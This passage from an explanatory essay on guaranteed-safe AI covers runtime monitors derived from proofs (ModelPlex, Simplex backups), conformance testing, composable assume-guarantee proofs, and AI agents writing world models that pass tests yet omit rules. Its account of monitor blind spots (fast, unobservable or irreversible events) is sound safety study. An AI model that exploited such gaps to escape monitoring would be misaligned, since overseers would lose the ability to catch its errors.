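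The assumption about the pilot has failed in practice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The model doesn't include an air traffic controller, so it can't represent this conflict.

Jeannin and colleagues' comparison also covers only the table's points, but ACAS X interpolates scores for situations between them. Suppose advice A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between, A and B both score 5, so ACAS X picks C. A check of the two points wouldn't cover C, because it isn't the best advice at either. They therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

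### ModelPlex: a monitor derived from the proof

One way to close that gap is to check each piece of advice in flight, before the pilot gets it, and replace it if it falls outside the safe region. Jeannin and colleagues discussed this option with the ACAS X developers. It follows a general method by two of the project's researchers, Mitsch and Platzer, which *ModelPlex* (2016) illustrates with a water tank.

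A controller adjusts the flow f into a tank at least every ε seconds, and the water level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. In the model, x′ = f, and the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε. The upper limit prevents the tank from overflowing before the next decision, so the tank provably never overflows in the model.

A monitor that reports an overflow would be accurate but too late. ModelPlex asks instead whether any run of the verified model could lead from the previous measurement to the current one. The theorem prover simplifies this question in advance, by solving the differential equation and eliminating whatever would be slow to evaluate, until only arithmetic remains. If x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the flow and the time since the last decision, the monitor checks that

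−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 liters and now contains 95. Every 10 seconds, the controller runs and can set a flow of up to 0.5 liters per second. If it sets the flow to 0.4, the model predicts a level of 99 liters after 10 seconds. A reading of 98 shows that the model is wrong, perhaps because of a leak, even though the tank is not in danger of overflowing.

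Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the monitor's check, the current state is safe. The theorem about the model then applies to this run of the real tank. This guarantee doesn't cover the next run or establish that the model is right in general.

This check is the model monitor, and the method produces two others. A controller monitor checks a decision before it reaches the valves. A prediction monitor checks that the decision will remain safe until the next measurement even if the physics deviates from the model by a stated amount. Real sensors and valves are imprecise, so the model must allow for some error, or the monitors would raise the alarm constantly.

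You can build a controller monitor without knowing how the controller works, which makes this kind of monitor suitable for AI. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses one for a car controlled by a neural network. In a simple example, the main condition is p + Tv⁺ > 0, where p is the car's position, T is the time until the next decision and v⁺ is the velocity the network sets. With p = 30 meters and T = 1 second, the monitor accepts a velocity of −25 meters per second and rejects −35.

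The software that runs the monitor could also contain errors. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to translate a verified model into a working controller with monitors, and tried it on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical model matches the real system, which the monitors check during operation.

### A monitor for the heated room

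The heated room shows what such a check can achieve. Its model has a heater of at most 200 W, an outside temperature of at most 20 °C and walls that conduct at least 8 watts per degree. Let the heat capacity C be 10,000 joules per kelvin. At 40 °C the walls remove at least 160 W, so the model allows the temperature to rise by at most

(200 − 160)/10,000 = 0.004 K/s

The forgotten computer adds 100 W, which allows a rise of up to 0.014 K/s. Over one minute, the model allows a rise of 0.23 K, and the computer can produce 0.82 K. If the thermometer is accurate to 0.1 K, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 0.2 K. A monitor that raises the alarm above 0.43 K will therefore detect the computer in this case and never give a false alarm.

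The monitor won't always detect the computer. If it is 10 °C outside and the walls conduct 10 watts per degree, a room at 40 °C loses 300 W, so its temperature stays constant with both the heater and the computer running. The model allows a constant temperature, so the monitor detects no violation, but the room isn't overheating either.

In the dangerous case, the room would eventually settle at 57.5 °C. The time it takes to get from 40 °C to 50 °C is

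(C/G) × ln((57.5 − 40)/(57.5 − 50)) = 1,250 × ln(17.5/7.5) ≈ 1,060 seconds

or about 18 minutes. The alarm comes after one minute, so there is plenty of time to switch the heater off.

Here, the backup controller switches the heater off. Engineers call a design Simplex if it combines an unverified controller, a monitor and a simpler backup that they trust. But the backup also needs a proof. With the heater off, only the hidden source warms the room. At 50 °C the walls remove at least 8 × 30 = 240 W, so the room stays below 50 °C unless the hidden source exceeds 240 W. If the source gives off 300 W, the room will pass the limit even with the heater off, and the monitor can only report it.

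The backup therefore needs its own assumption about what the model leaves out. Mitsch and Platzer likewise conclude that, for physical systems in general, no backup can guarantee safety if reality can be arbitrarily far from the model. The monitor and backup do let the proof rest on a weaker assumption. With them, it can tolerate 240 W of unexpected heat, up from just under 40 W.

We can build this limit into a prediction monitor. Suppose it runs once a minute and leaves the heater on only if the room can't reach 50 °C in the next minute, even with 240 W of hidden heat. After allowing for the thermometer's error, the monitor would switch the heater off at about 48.6 °C. This rule keeps the room safe without a check on how fast the temperature rises, but that check is still useful because it reveals the model's error about 13 minutes sooner, giving someone time to look for the computer.

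A backup also has to work from whatever state the system is in. In ACAS X, the backup would be some other advice that passes the safety test, but no such advice exists at 11 to 14 billion points in the table. The monitor therefore has to intervene before the aircraft reach one of those points.

### Conformance testing: widening the model to fit the data

The owner of the room might try to estimate the hidden heat from recordings. Conformance testing does this systematically. Engineers start with an ordinary model, add uncertain quantities, and widen their ranges until the model's possible behaviors include everything recorded. An optimization program keeps the ranges as small as possible.

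In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied reachset-conformant modeling to a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight braking tests with cold, hot, wet and corroded brakes. A single conventional model fitted these conditions poorly. They then widened the model's predicted ranges to contain the measurements from six of the tests, and the ranges also contained those from the two held-back tests.

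When Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the brake's control software, the pressure built up faster and left the old model's range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. One new recording was enough to widen the model to include the new behavior. But they say that after such a change there is no statistical guarantee until engineers have collected enough new measurements.

The guarantee itself is a simple formula. If engineers fit k ranges to n tests, the expected probability that the model contains a new test is at least

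1 − k/(n + 1)

The brake model had six ranges and six tests, so the formula guarantees a probability of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Guaranteeing 99% would take 599 tests, and reducing the chance of a miss to 10⁻⁴, the figure in Dalrymple's harm bound, would take 59,999. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. The new test must also be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mixture of conditions. All eight tests used the same commanded pressure, so they provide no guarantee for a driver who brakes differently.

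This limitation matters for backups. Suppose the walls of the heated room conduct exactly 10 watts per degree, and all the recordings come from days with the heater at 200 W, the computer on and 20 °C outside. The room settles at 50 °C. An engineer who doesn't know about the computer could lower the model's conductance to 6.7 watts per degree, and the model would then contain every recording. But it would predict that the room cools to 20 °C with the heater off, when the real room stays at 30 °C. The engineer has adjusted the wrong quantity, and the error appears only when the backup takes over and turns the heater off. Adding an uncertain heat source to the model would have been better, and Lützow and colleagues recommend including such additive terms.

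How closely a model must fit depends on what we want to prove. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, illustrate this with a pendulum. It hangs at rest until a small disturbance shifts it left or right, where it stays for the next two measurements. At each measurement, the model allows both "left" and "right". A recording that goes from left to right therefore passes if each measurement is checked separately, although no single run of the model produces it. Checking measurements separately is enough to prove that a quantity never exceeds a limit. Proving something about the order of events, such as that every alarm leads to a shutdown, requires a model that reproduces whole recordings. Their method can establish either kind of fit, and they tested it on two simulated systems and data from an industrial robot.

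Conformance testing gives engineers a systematic way to choose the slack in a monitor, but it doesn't produce a sound overapproximation of the real system because it can only include effects in the recordings. The tests also show that very little data can widen a model, which is convenient but makes the result easy to overrate.

### If there is a guarantee, why monitor?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. This is a fair complaint about an unconditional guarantee, since we wouldn't need a thermometer if we knew the room would stay below 50 °C whatever happened.

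But the guarantee holds only if the equation and its limits match the real tank. The monitor tests whether they do. ModelPlex needs both the theorem and the monitor, because the theorem applies to the real tank only when the measurements pass the monitor's test.

However, the guarantee for the monitored room still requires that the hidden heat not exceed 240 W, that the thermometer work, and that the heater switch off when told. The thermometer can't confirm the heat limit in advance. Each layer of protection replaces an assumption with one that is easier to believe, which is progress, but some assumption always remains. Hatfield-Dodds is right that "guaranteed safe" suggests a stronger assurance than this.

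### Where monitoring fails

A monitor helps only if someone or something can notice the problem, act on it and have the action work before harm occurs. In the room, there are 18 minutes for this. But if a wastepaper basket catches fire and gives off 5,000 W, the room passes 50 °C in about 20 seconds. A monitor that takes a reading once a minute may miss the whole event, and switching off the heater would not keep the room below 50 °C.

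Aircraft encounters also often leave little time to respond. In one ACAS X counterexample, the aircraft are about 7 seconds from a possible collision. The system gives no new advice for one second and the pilot takes three seconds to respond, and by then it is too late. In the Spanish blackout, only 24 seconds passed between the first transformer's disconnection and the loss of the lines to France, which was too little time for staff to connect equipment by hand. Automatic controls would have been faster, but someone has to install them beforehand.

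Other failures are hard to observe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some properties can be verified but not monitored directly. Before monitoring a property, we have to establish which variables and events are observable, how much history the monitor must keep and how it should represent uncertainty. Dalrymple's harm bound is an extreme case, because no sensor can measure what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

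Even data about observable quantities can reach the monitor with errors, out of order or incomplete. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) reports that most tools for monitoring sensor data streams don't explicitly account for measurement errors, so their verdicts may give false confidence. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. It also mentions that missing data from drones can produce false readings, and that engineers handle these by adjusting the monitors manually.

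Monitoring is weakest against actions that can't be undone. If a DNA synthesizer makes a dangerous sequence and someone releases the product, the first evidence that the model is wrong may be a sick patient. Switching off the synthesizer then won't stop the infection, so for this kind of action the model has to be right before the machine starts.

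## Whether valid parts make a valid whole: joint military simulation and composable proofs

The collision avoidance proof covers only two aircraft, and it took people hundreds of hours. A world model for a power grid would have thousands of parts, and their owners would keep changing them, so proving everything again after each change would be impractical. Checking each part separately and then drawing a conclusion about the whole would take much less work. In the 1990s, the US Department of Defense tried to assemble a simulation of joint warfare from separately developed parts. Researchers who studied such efforts concluded that accurate parts don't guarantee an accurate whole, and mathematicians have since worked out what else we need to know about the parts.

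### The Joint Simulation System

The American armed services train commanders with simulated battles. In 1991 they began linking their existing simulations through a common protocol, but *Military Training* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the individual models were limited and that the services still had no valid environment for joint training. The Joint Simulation System (JSIMS) was supposed to replace these linked models. According to GAO, a first usable version was due by 1999 and full capability by 2003.

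Work on JSIMS began in 1996, according to Tiron's *Pentagon cancels program with 'checkered' past*. By then each service had started developing its own new tactical simulation, and the Pentagon didn't want to end up with systems that couldn't work together. JSIMS was meant to put seven component models on one virtual battlefield, including a land model, a maritime model, an air and space model, and several models of intelligence gathering. Commanders would use their real command systems and not notice that the battle was simulated.

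JSIMS was formally required to be composable, meaning that users could select components and assemble them in different combinations. Preparing a large exercise typically took a year, but JSIMS was supposed to let people compose a new simulation in 96 hours.

The project was difficult from early on. Route Fifty's *DOD integrates best sim tools* (1997) reported that the services were writing their models in several programming languages and that object-oriented designs did not translate easily between them. In 1998 JSIMS absorbed the Army's land model and several other systems, which gave it a domain that *WARSIM 2000*, a paper on the Army model, calls "staggeringly complex". The Department of Defense (2002) blamed a further delay on "unanticipated technical complexities" in the software. In December 2002 the deputy secretary of defense ordered development to end just as the program delivered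 its first version.

Users tested that version anyway. The Department of Defense's *Joint Simulation System (JSIMS)*, a report by its test office, lists what went wrong:

- Users had trouble setting the system up at their own sites.
- The component models had trouble starting together, and the system was unstable once it ran.
- It could not keep up with real time, even in small scenarios.
- It had problems exchanging data with real command systems.
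- Some functions were missing and others produced errors.

Joint Forces Command suspended its plans to train with JSIMS, and the program office closed on 1 October 2003. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Summary Tables* (2003) cut the estimated total cost from $1,293 million to $931 million, mostly by removing funds for later years. The lower estimate still included some future spending. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Rethinks Joint Simulation And Training* puts the cost at about $1 billion over ten years.

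The official reviews of JSIMS don't show that valid models fail to combine into a valid whole, because the system rarely ran well enough for anyone to find out whether its battles were realistic. The causes of its failure were also partly organizational. Tiron, in *Computer simulations bolster joint-service combat training*, quotes a source in the program who thought that any program with "joint" in its name starts at a disadvantage. Tiron also reports that after the cancellation, Joint Forces Command connected simulations that the services already had, with promising early results. So the services could connect simulations for a particular exercise. JSIMS had promised a library from which people could quickly assemble a sound simulation for any purpose, which is much harder.

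### What has to match when two models meet

The Pentagon's modeling office asked the research institute RAND why composability was so hard to achieve. In *Prospects for composability of models and simulations*, Davis and Anderson (2004) summarize the resulting 2003 study, which covers military models in general. They write that a decade of effort had produced "only limited success" and advise the Pentagon to stop overselling the idea.

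The study sorts the obstacles into four groups: the complexity of the system being modeled, the difficulty of the model's purpose, the state of the science and technology, and human factors such as management and skill. A better standard for connecting software helps with only some of these obstacles. If nobody understands how an enemy commander makes decisions, the model of that commander will be poor even if it connects well to the other models.

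*Composability* (Davis, 2006), an appendix to a National Research Council report, explains why overselling does lasting damage. If the government demands models that anyone can plug together, the bidder who promises the most may win. Developers then have a reason to hide the shortcomings of what they deliver, and managers don't invest in fixing problems they haven't heard about.

Davis also separates five ways in which two models can fail to fit. The table adds some simpler examples to Davis's own.

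| What must be right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Syntax: model B can read model A's output | A sends text and B expects a number |
| Semantics: both attach the same meaning to it | A sends degrees Fahrenheit and B reads them as Celsius |
| Pragmatics: both use it in the same context | A's "force ratio" is for a whole theater of war, and B needs the ratio in one battalion's fight |
| Assumptions: A's way of calculating it suits B | A's "temperature" is an average along a path through the ocean, and B needs the temperature at the surface |
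| Validity: the shared assumptions are true | Both models assume a wall that conducts 8 watts per degree, and the real wall conducts 6 |

The Pentagon's standard for connecting simulations, the High Level Architecture, ensures only that the syntax is compatible. FMI and Modelica can also record units, which would catch the Fahrenheit error. But a program can't detect the last three kinds of failure unless somebody has written down the context and assumptions. Even then, comparing the two models wouldn't reveal that the real wall conducts 6 watts per degree.

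### Two valid models, one invalid composite

Mikel Petty and Eric Weisel, two simulation researchers, tried to describe mathematically how simulation models combine. *Models, Composability, and Validity* (Weisel, 2004) distinguishes whether we can connect components from whether the connected models mean anything. *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection* (Page) describes the theory, in which a model is a computable function that turns one list of whole numbers into another. Composing two models means feeding the output of one function into the other. We judge a model's validity by comparing its output with that of an imaginary "perfect model", whose outputs always match the real system.

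Under these definitions, valid parts can easily form an invalid composite. Suppose a tracking model estimates the distance to a target in whole kilometers, and its users accept an error of 1 km. A missile model outputs "hit" if the target is at most 20 km away and "miss" otherwise, which exactly matches the real missile. If the real target is 21 km away, the tracking model can estimate 20 km and still be within the accepted error. The composite then outputs "hit", but the real missile falls short.

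Page describes the general case, in which two models each meet an objective but their combination does not. In *Credibility “for EACH USE”*, a participant in an email exchange with Waites (2021) recalled that Petty had proved a stronger result, that we can't assert anything about whether a composition of two valid models is valid. Waites thought this was very likely true in general but pointed out that we can say something in specific cases. For example, if a system's rate of change is the sum of two models' rates, we can alternate between running each model for a short step, and the error shrinks as the steps get shorter.

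The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because "valid" is very little information. It helps to know how sensitive the second model is to its input. If its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the two models have errors of at most ε₁ and ε₂, then the composite's error is at most

Lε₁ + ε₂

A truck that burns 0.4 liters per kilometer has L = 0.4, so a 1 km error in distance adds at most 0.4 liters to the fuel error. No such L exists for the missile, because a change of 1 km can turn a hit into a miss.

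When two models use each other's outputs as inputs, errors can pass back and forth between them. If each model has sensitivity L below 1 and an error of at most ε on its own, the error in each model's output when they are connected is at most ε/(1 − L). This bound is 1.5ε for L = 1/3 and 10ε for L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, this argument gives no bound.

Choosing the parts is also a problem. Page and J. M. Opper asked whether a program could pick components from a library to meet a list of objectives, as the 96-hour requirement seemed to demand. A library of 50 components has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. They proved that the problem is NP-complete, even if the components' descriptions are enough to determine whether a given combination works. This means that no known method can solve it in a manageable time for every large library.

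For a world model, finding a good combination is probably easier than writing descriptions that are sufficient for checking one. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and an AI system may often find a good combination quickly. If the descriptions are sufficient, checking a proposed combination is easy, just as checking a certificate is easier than finding one.

### Wiring diagrams

Page ended by calling for "algebras and calculi of composition", rules that would let us reason about connected models the way we reason about sums and products. ARIA has funded this kind of work because it wants to unify modeling languages. Much of this work uses wiring diagrams.

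A wiring diagram has boxes and wires inside a frame. Each box represents a part with inputs and outputs, and each wire shows which output supplies which input. The frame also has inputs and outputs, so we can use the whole diagram as a single box in a larger one. In a diagram of two adjoining rooms, each room is a box with the other room's temperature as an input and its own temperature as an output, and two wires connect the boxes. The frame's inputs are the outside temperature and the heater settings. The two-room diagram can be one box in a diagram of a street.

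Capucci and Myers (2026) attach proofs to such diagrams in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Matteo Capucci is at the University of Strathclyde and David Jaz Myers is at the Topos Institute, and both had ARIA grants. Each box in their framework has a state, an output that depends only on the state, and a rule for how the state changes in response to an input. This description covers computer programs that run in steps, differential equations with inputs, and certain decision processes with random outcomes.

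A certificate for a box names a set of safe states, an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs. We have to check that

- from a safe state, with inputs that satisfy the assumption, the box stays in a safe state
- in every safe state, the output satisfies the guarantee

The diagram needs its own check. The boxes' guarantees, together with the frame's assumption about the outside, must imply every box's assumption about its inputs. The boxes' guarantees must also imply whatever the frame guarantees to the outside. If the boxes and the diagram pass their checks, the whole system has a certificate. Checking the wiring doesn't require looking inside any box.

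Another of their rules transfers certificates between levels of detail. If every change in a detailed model corresponds to a change in a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler model also covers the detailed one. Dalrymple's Level 4 uses the same reasoning, where a coarse model must allow everything the detailed physics can do.

Capucci and Myers credit assume-guarantee reasoning to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, whose paper on it appeared in 1985. Their contribution is to show that the same rules for combining proofs apply to many kinds of system, so researchers don't need to invent and justify a rule for each kind.

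### The two-room proof

Suppose each room has a heater of at most 200 W, loses 8 watts per degree to outside air at 20 °C or less, and exchanges 4 watts per degree with its neighbor. With temperatures T₁ and T₂, the equation for room 1 is

C dT₁/dt = P₁ − 8(T₁ − Ta) − 4(T₁ − T₂)

and the equation for room 2 is the same with the subscripts exchanged. We want to prove that both rooms stay at or below 45 °C.

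The certificate for each room has the assumption "my neighbor is at or below 45 °C" and the guarantee "I am at or below 45 °C". With the heater at full power, 20 °C outside and the neighbor at 45 °C, room 1 would settle at

(200 + 8 × 20 + 4 × 45)/12 = (360 + 180)/12 = 45 °C

A cooler neighboring room or a weaker heater only lowers this. So each room stays within the limit if the other does.

This looks like a circular argument. If both rooms were at 60 °C, both statements would still be true, because neither covers a room with a hot neighbor. Logic alone can't rule out this case. But temperatures change gradually, and the rooms start below the limit, so we can ask which room would pass it first.

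Suppose a room eventually exceeds the 45 °C limit and reaches 45 + δ °C, for some positive δ. At the first moment either room reaches that temperature, the other is no hotter, so no heat enters through the shared wall. The outer wall removes at least 8 × (25 + δ) = 200 + 8δ watts, which is more than the heater supplies, so the room is cooling. But a room can't be cooling at the moment it first warms to a given temperature. So neither room ever reaches 45 + δ °C, however small δ is, and both stay at or below 45 °C.

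The argument fails without the starting condition. If room 1 starts at 45 °C and room 2 at 60 °C, both with full heating, room 1 warms to about 46.9 °C before it cools again. Like determinate co-simulation, the argument also requires a system without instantaneous loops. Two displays that instantly copy each other could both show 60, even though each shows at most 45 whenever the other does. Capucci and Myers exclude such loops by making a box's output depend only on its state.

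The limit must be one that each room stays within whenever its neighbor does. For a limit of 40 °C, the same formula gives (360 + 160)/12 ≈ 43.3 °C, so a room could exceed 40 °C even if its neighbor did not. For 50 °C it gives about 46.7 °C, which is below the limit, so the check passes. The lowest limit that works is 45 °C.

The method extends to a building with many rooms. A room at 45 °C gets no heat from neighbors at or below 45 °C, so every room with the same heater and outer wall passes the same check. A room with no outer wall fails it, because with four neighbors at 45 °C it would settle at 45 + 200/16 = 57.5 °C. Its neighbors could then no longer assume that all adjacent rooms stay at or below 45 °C. The engineer learns this from one room's calculation, without simulating the building.

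### Adding up Lyapunov functions

The two-room proof shows that the temperatures stay below a limit, but engineers often also want a system to return to its normal state after a disturbance. They can prove that it does with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the normal state and, everywhere else, positive and decreasing over time. One example is the squared distance V used to prove the two coupled FMUs stable.

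For a part with inputs, the condition is looser. Write φ for the part's Lyapunov function. Capucci and Myers require, roughly, that

rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − κ(φ)

where κ(φ) is the rate at which φ drains away by itself and α(input) is the most that the input can add. Such a part has input-to-state stability. A small disturbance causes only a small deviation, and the deviation dies out after the disturbance ends.

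Such parts are hard to combine because one part's output acts as a disturbance to another. Capucci and Myers show that we can add the parts' Lyapunov functions if there is enough slack, meaning that each part's function decreases by more than its output raises the other parts' functions. They work this out for two systems, where the first one's output feeds into the second.

The same accounting works for the two rooms, which supply each other. With full heating and 20 °C outside, both rooms settle at 45 °C. Let x₁ and x₂ be their distances from that temperature, and let φ₁ = Cx₁²/2. Then

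φ₁′ = −12x₁² + 4x₁x₂ ≤ −10x₁² + 2x₂²

because 4x₁x₂ is never more than 2x₁² + 2x₂². Room 2 has the matching inequality. When we add them, each room drains ten units and adds two to its neighbor:

(φ₁ + φ₂)′ ≤ −8(x₁² + x₂²)

So the sum always falls, and both rooms return to 45 °C. As with the two FMUs, each owner needs to publish only an inequality, here with the numbers 10 and 2.

If an owner published a much looser inequality, in which the neighbor could add 12 units, the same rooms would fail the check. A composed proof therefore depends on how tight the published guarantees are. It also needs a Lyapunov function for each part, which can be hard to find if the part is complicated.

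### What the software can do

Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and leave practical software for checking models to future work. Their results cover only stability and staying within a set of safe states, but they plan to extend the approach to properties that unfold over time, such as "every alarm leads to a shutdown".

CatColab, a free web program from the Topos Institute, shows how people might draw such models. The user picks a kind of diagram, such as a Petri net or a stock-and-flow diagram, and the program enforces the rules for that kind. Several people can edit a diagram together. The program can search some diagrams for feedback loops, and it can turn some into differential equations and plot a simulation.

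In a diagram of causes and effects, for instance, we could draw an arrow from each room's temperature to the other's, marked to show that a rise in one causes a rise in the other. A search of the diagram would find a reinforcing loop, which is often a sign of runaway growth. But the temperatures don't run away, because a rise of 1 degree in one room raises the other by only a third of a degree. The arrows don't include that number. A simulation would include it, but would cover only the cases someone ran. These features help people build and review a model, but proving the 45 °C limit is a separate task.

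Other researchers have built software that checks a composed model as a whole. Mahmood (2013), in *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation*, found that most frameworks for composing simulations had little or no support for verifying the composed model. Mahmood's framework translates components into formal models and searches the states the composed model can reach. One test case was an artillery unit with an observer, a headquarters and several batteries.

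Such a search can find problems at the connections that nobody anticipated, but the number of states grows very quickly. If we round each room's temperature to one of 100 levels, 20 rooms have 10⁴⁰ combined states. Mahmood needed a technique to reduce the number of states even for the artillery model. A composed proof for the 20 rooms needs only 20 small checks, plus one for the wiring.

### A wire missing from the diagram

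Suppose the person in room 1 is too warm and installs a portable air conditioner, with its exhaust hose leading into room 2. It moves 120 W of heat from room 1 to room 2. We can ignore the power it uses, which would only add to the heat. The diagram has no wire for this machine.

With both heaters at full power, the real rooms now settle at temperatures that satisfy

12T₁ = 360 − 120 + 4T₂
12T₂ = 360 + 120 + 4T₁

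The solution is T₁ = 37.5 °C and T₂ = 52.5 °C. Room 2 is 7.5 °C above the proved limit and also above the 50 °C limit in the original safety specification.

As with the forgotten computer, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to this building, because it covers rooms connected only by a shared wall. Engineers who tested each room before the machine arrived would have found both models accurate, and those models still describe the heaters and walls correctly.

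The computer was missing from one component model, so the person responsible for that model had some chance of finding the omission. The air conditioner's effect lies between two components, and the owner of either one could reasonably regard it as someone else's concern. The rooms still average 45 °C and lose 400 W to the outside, as the model predicts, so a monitor that checked only the building's total heat loss would not raise an alarm, although a monitor in room 2 would.

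The single room's allowance for unforeseen heat also works here. With up to 30 W of unforeseen heat in each room, the limit is again 48.75 °C, and the circular argument still holds. The air conditioner's 120 W far exceeds this allowance, but anyone installing a machine can now compare its heat output with the 30 W limit.

### What composed proofs add, and what is left to validation

Engineers already build large systems from parts with agreed interfaces. A composition theorem specifies exactly what an interface must include for a conclusion about the whole to follow. The interface needs more than a list of variables and units. For the two rooms, it also needs a temperature limit that each room assumes and guarantees.

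This makes changes much easier to check. If the owner of room 1 replaces the heater, only room 1's certificate needs rechecking, as long as the room's guarantee stays the same. In the JSIMS approach, a change to the land model could affect the battle in ways that people would discover only by running all the components together.

The theorems also make failures easier to locate than in a large simulation, where any component or connection might be responsible for a strange result. When the proof for a building fails, either some room can't meet its guarantee or some assumption has no guarantee to support it.

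The parts still need validation, but the guarantees show which measurements matter. For the 45 °C limit, engineers have to measure the outer walls but not the wall between the rooms.

Validating the diagram is harder. An engineer who draws no wire between two boxes implicitly claims that neither part directly affects the other. A diagram with 20 boxes has 190 pairs, and one with 1,000 has almost half a million. Most of the claims are obviously true, but somebody has to notice the few that aren't. Even thorough tests of separate components can't reveal a missing wire, so engineers also have to observe the parts working together.

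*Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023), a research roadmap for modeling and simulation, still considers existing ways of composing simulation models insufficient, because submodels interfere with each other while they run. It suggests stating what must not change in each component and checking this again in the composed model. That would catch harmful interactions among the components as modeled. But the air conditioner isn't in the composed model either, so only measurements in the building would reveal it.

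People can sometimes force a system they build to match its diagram. A processor with memory protection stops one program from writing into another's memory, so the programs can interact only through the channels that the designers allow. A landlord could likewise forbid machines that move heat between rooms, and inspect for them. Enforcement is much harder for a model that joins an epidemic to a power grid. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity even if the diagram shows no such connection, and nobody can forbid that effect.

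## World models written by AI: what automation changes

Guaranteed-safe AI depends on AI systems doing most of the modeling and proving, because the proofs alone would take people far too long. As of late 2026, AI systems can do both for small systems, sometimes without human help, which removes much of the labor that kept formal models small. Somebody still has to check whether a model is accurate, and several 2026 studies show how an AI-written model can pass its tests and still be wrong.

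### Learning a game, then proving that nobody can win it

Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, a paper from October, had AI agents learn unfamiliar games and prove theorems about them. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that doesn't tell players the rules or even the goal. An agent works in three stages:

1. It plays the game and writes each hypothesis about the rules as a small Python program. After every batch of moves, software checks all the hypotheses against everything recorded so far. The agent can't play on until it has corrected or withdrawn the ones that failed.
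2. It merges overlapping hypotheses into fewer, more general rules.
3. It translates the rules into Lean, a proof language whose small checking program accepts only valid proofs, and proves theorems about them.

In one game, the player presses buttons to move colored tiles into matching slots. The agent first wrote eleven hypotheses about four kinds of button, then replaced them with the single rule that every button only rearranges the tiles. Rearranging tiles can't change how many are yellow, so if a slot needs a yellow tile and somebody has recolored the only one, no sequence of presses can win.

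With Claude Opus 5, the agents cleared all 183 levels of the 25 public games. The typical game needed only six object types and ten rules. The Lean models reproduced a winning sequence for every level. For the tile game, the frozen rules correctly predicted the next layout in all 4,160 tests on modified boards.

A safety proof shows that no permitted sequence of actions leads to harm, just as a proof that a game is unwinnable shows that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a win. Pan and colleagues tested this kind of proof on two levels of another game, in which most actions use up a budget. They searched the game's program exhaustively and found that winning takes at least 19 units of budget on one level and 36 on the other. They then set the budgets at 18 and 35, which made both levels unwinnable, and asked the agents whether a win was possible.

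An agent can prove the answer by giving every state w a number V(w) that never exceeds the remaining cost of winning. The proof has to show that

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′)

for every permitted action a that leads from w to w′, and that V is at most zero once the game is won. Adding these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that its total cost is at least V at the start. In a corridor where each step costs one unit and the exit is ten steps away, V can be the number of steps left, so nobody gets out for less than ten. The argument covers routes that nobody has tried. But if the corridor has a hidden door that the model leaves out, the real cost may be three.

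Using Opus 5.5, the system produced valid Lean proofs in all six runs, three per level. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with ordinary coding tools produced none in twelve runs. Of the six minimum costs that the system proved, four were correct, setting aside confusion over whether the winning move adds to the cost. The other two were 20 when the correct minimum was 19, and 47 when it was 36. In one of these two runs, the agent hadn't discovered that a block collects fuel by growing onto it. In the other, the agent had attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked the shot.

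All six agents correctly concluded that the level was unwinnable. But if the budget had been 19, the model with a minimum of 20 would have supported an equally valid proof that the level was unwinnable, even though a player could have won. Both faulty models were not sound overapproximations because they left out moves that the game allows, and Lean can't detect such omissions.

The researchers then told these two agents only that a win existed below the minimum they had claimed. Each agent found its mistake within four more attempts and proved the right minimum. The researchers could give that hint only because they had searched the game's program, which they also used to establish that five of the six proofs carry over to the real game. A grid operator has no such program, so could not check proofs in either way.

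### Why a model that predicts well can mislead a planner

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026), which Pan and colleagues cite, studies this danger in detail. Aguilar Martín had language models write the rules of games as programs. A planner, here a standard search program, then used each program to choose its moves. Such programs are usually tested by checking whether they predict every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games.

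The main example is a small chess-like game with an extra rule: if both generals are alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. A model without this rule treats the result as a draw. In random play the rule decides about 2.5% of games, so a sample of 40 games misses it with probability

(1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰ ≈ 36%

A model without the rule then passes with 100% accuracy. It is also correct on more than 98% of the states the planner visits. But the rule decides about half of all games between competent players. A player with fewer pieces should attack before time runs out, but the model predicts a draw, so the planner has no reason to attack.

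Over 2,400 games, a planner without the tiebreak rule scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, counting a draw as half a win. A planner with the full rules scored 49.5% against such an opponent. Aguilar Martín also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 models from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine passed the test, all with samples in which the tiebreak never came up, and planners using those nine scored 34.5%.

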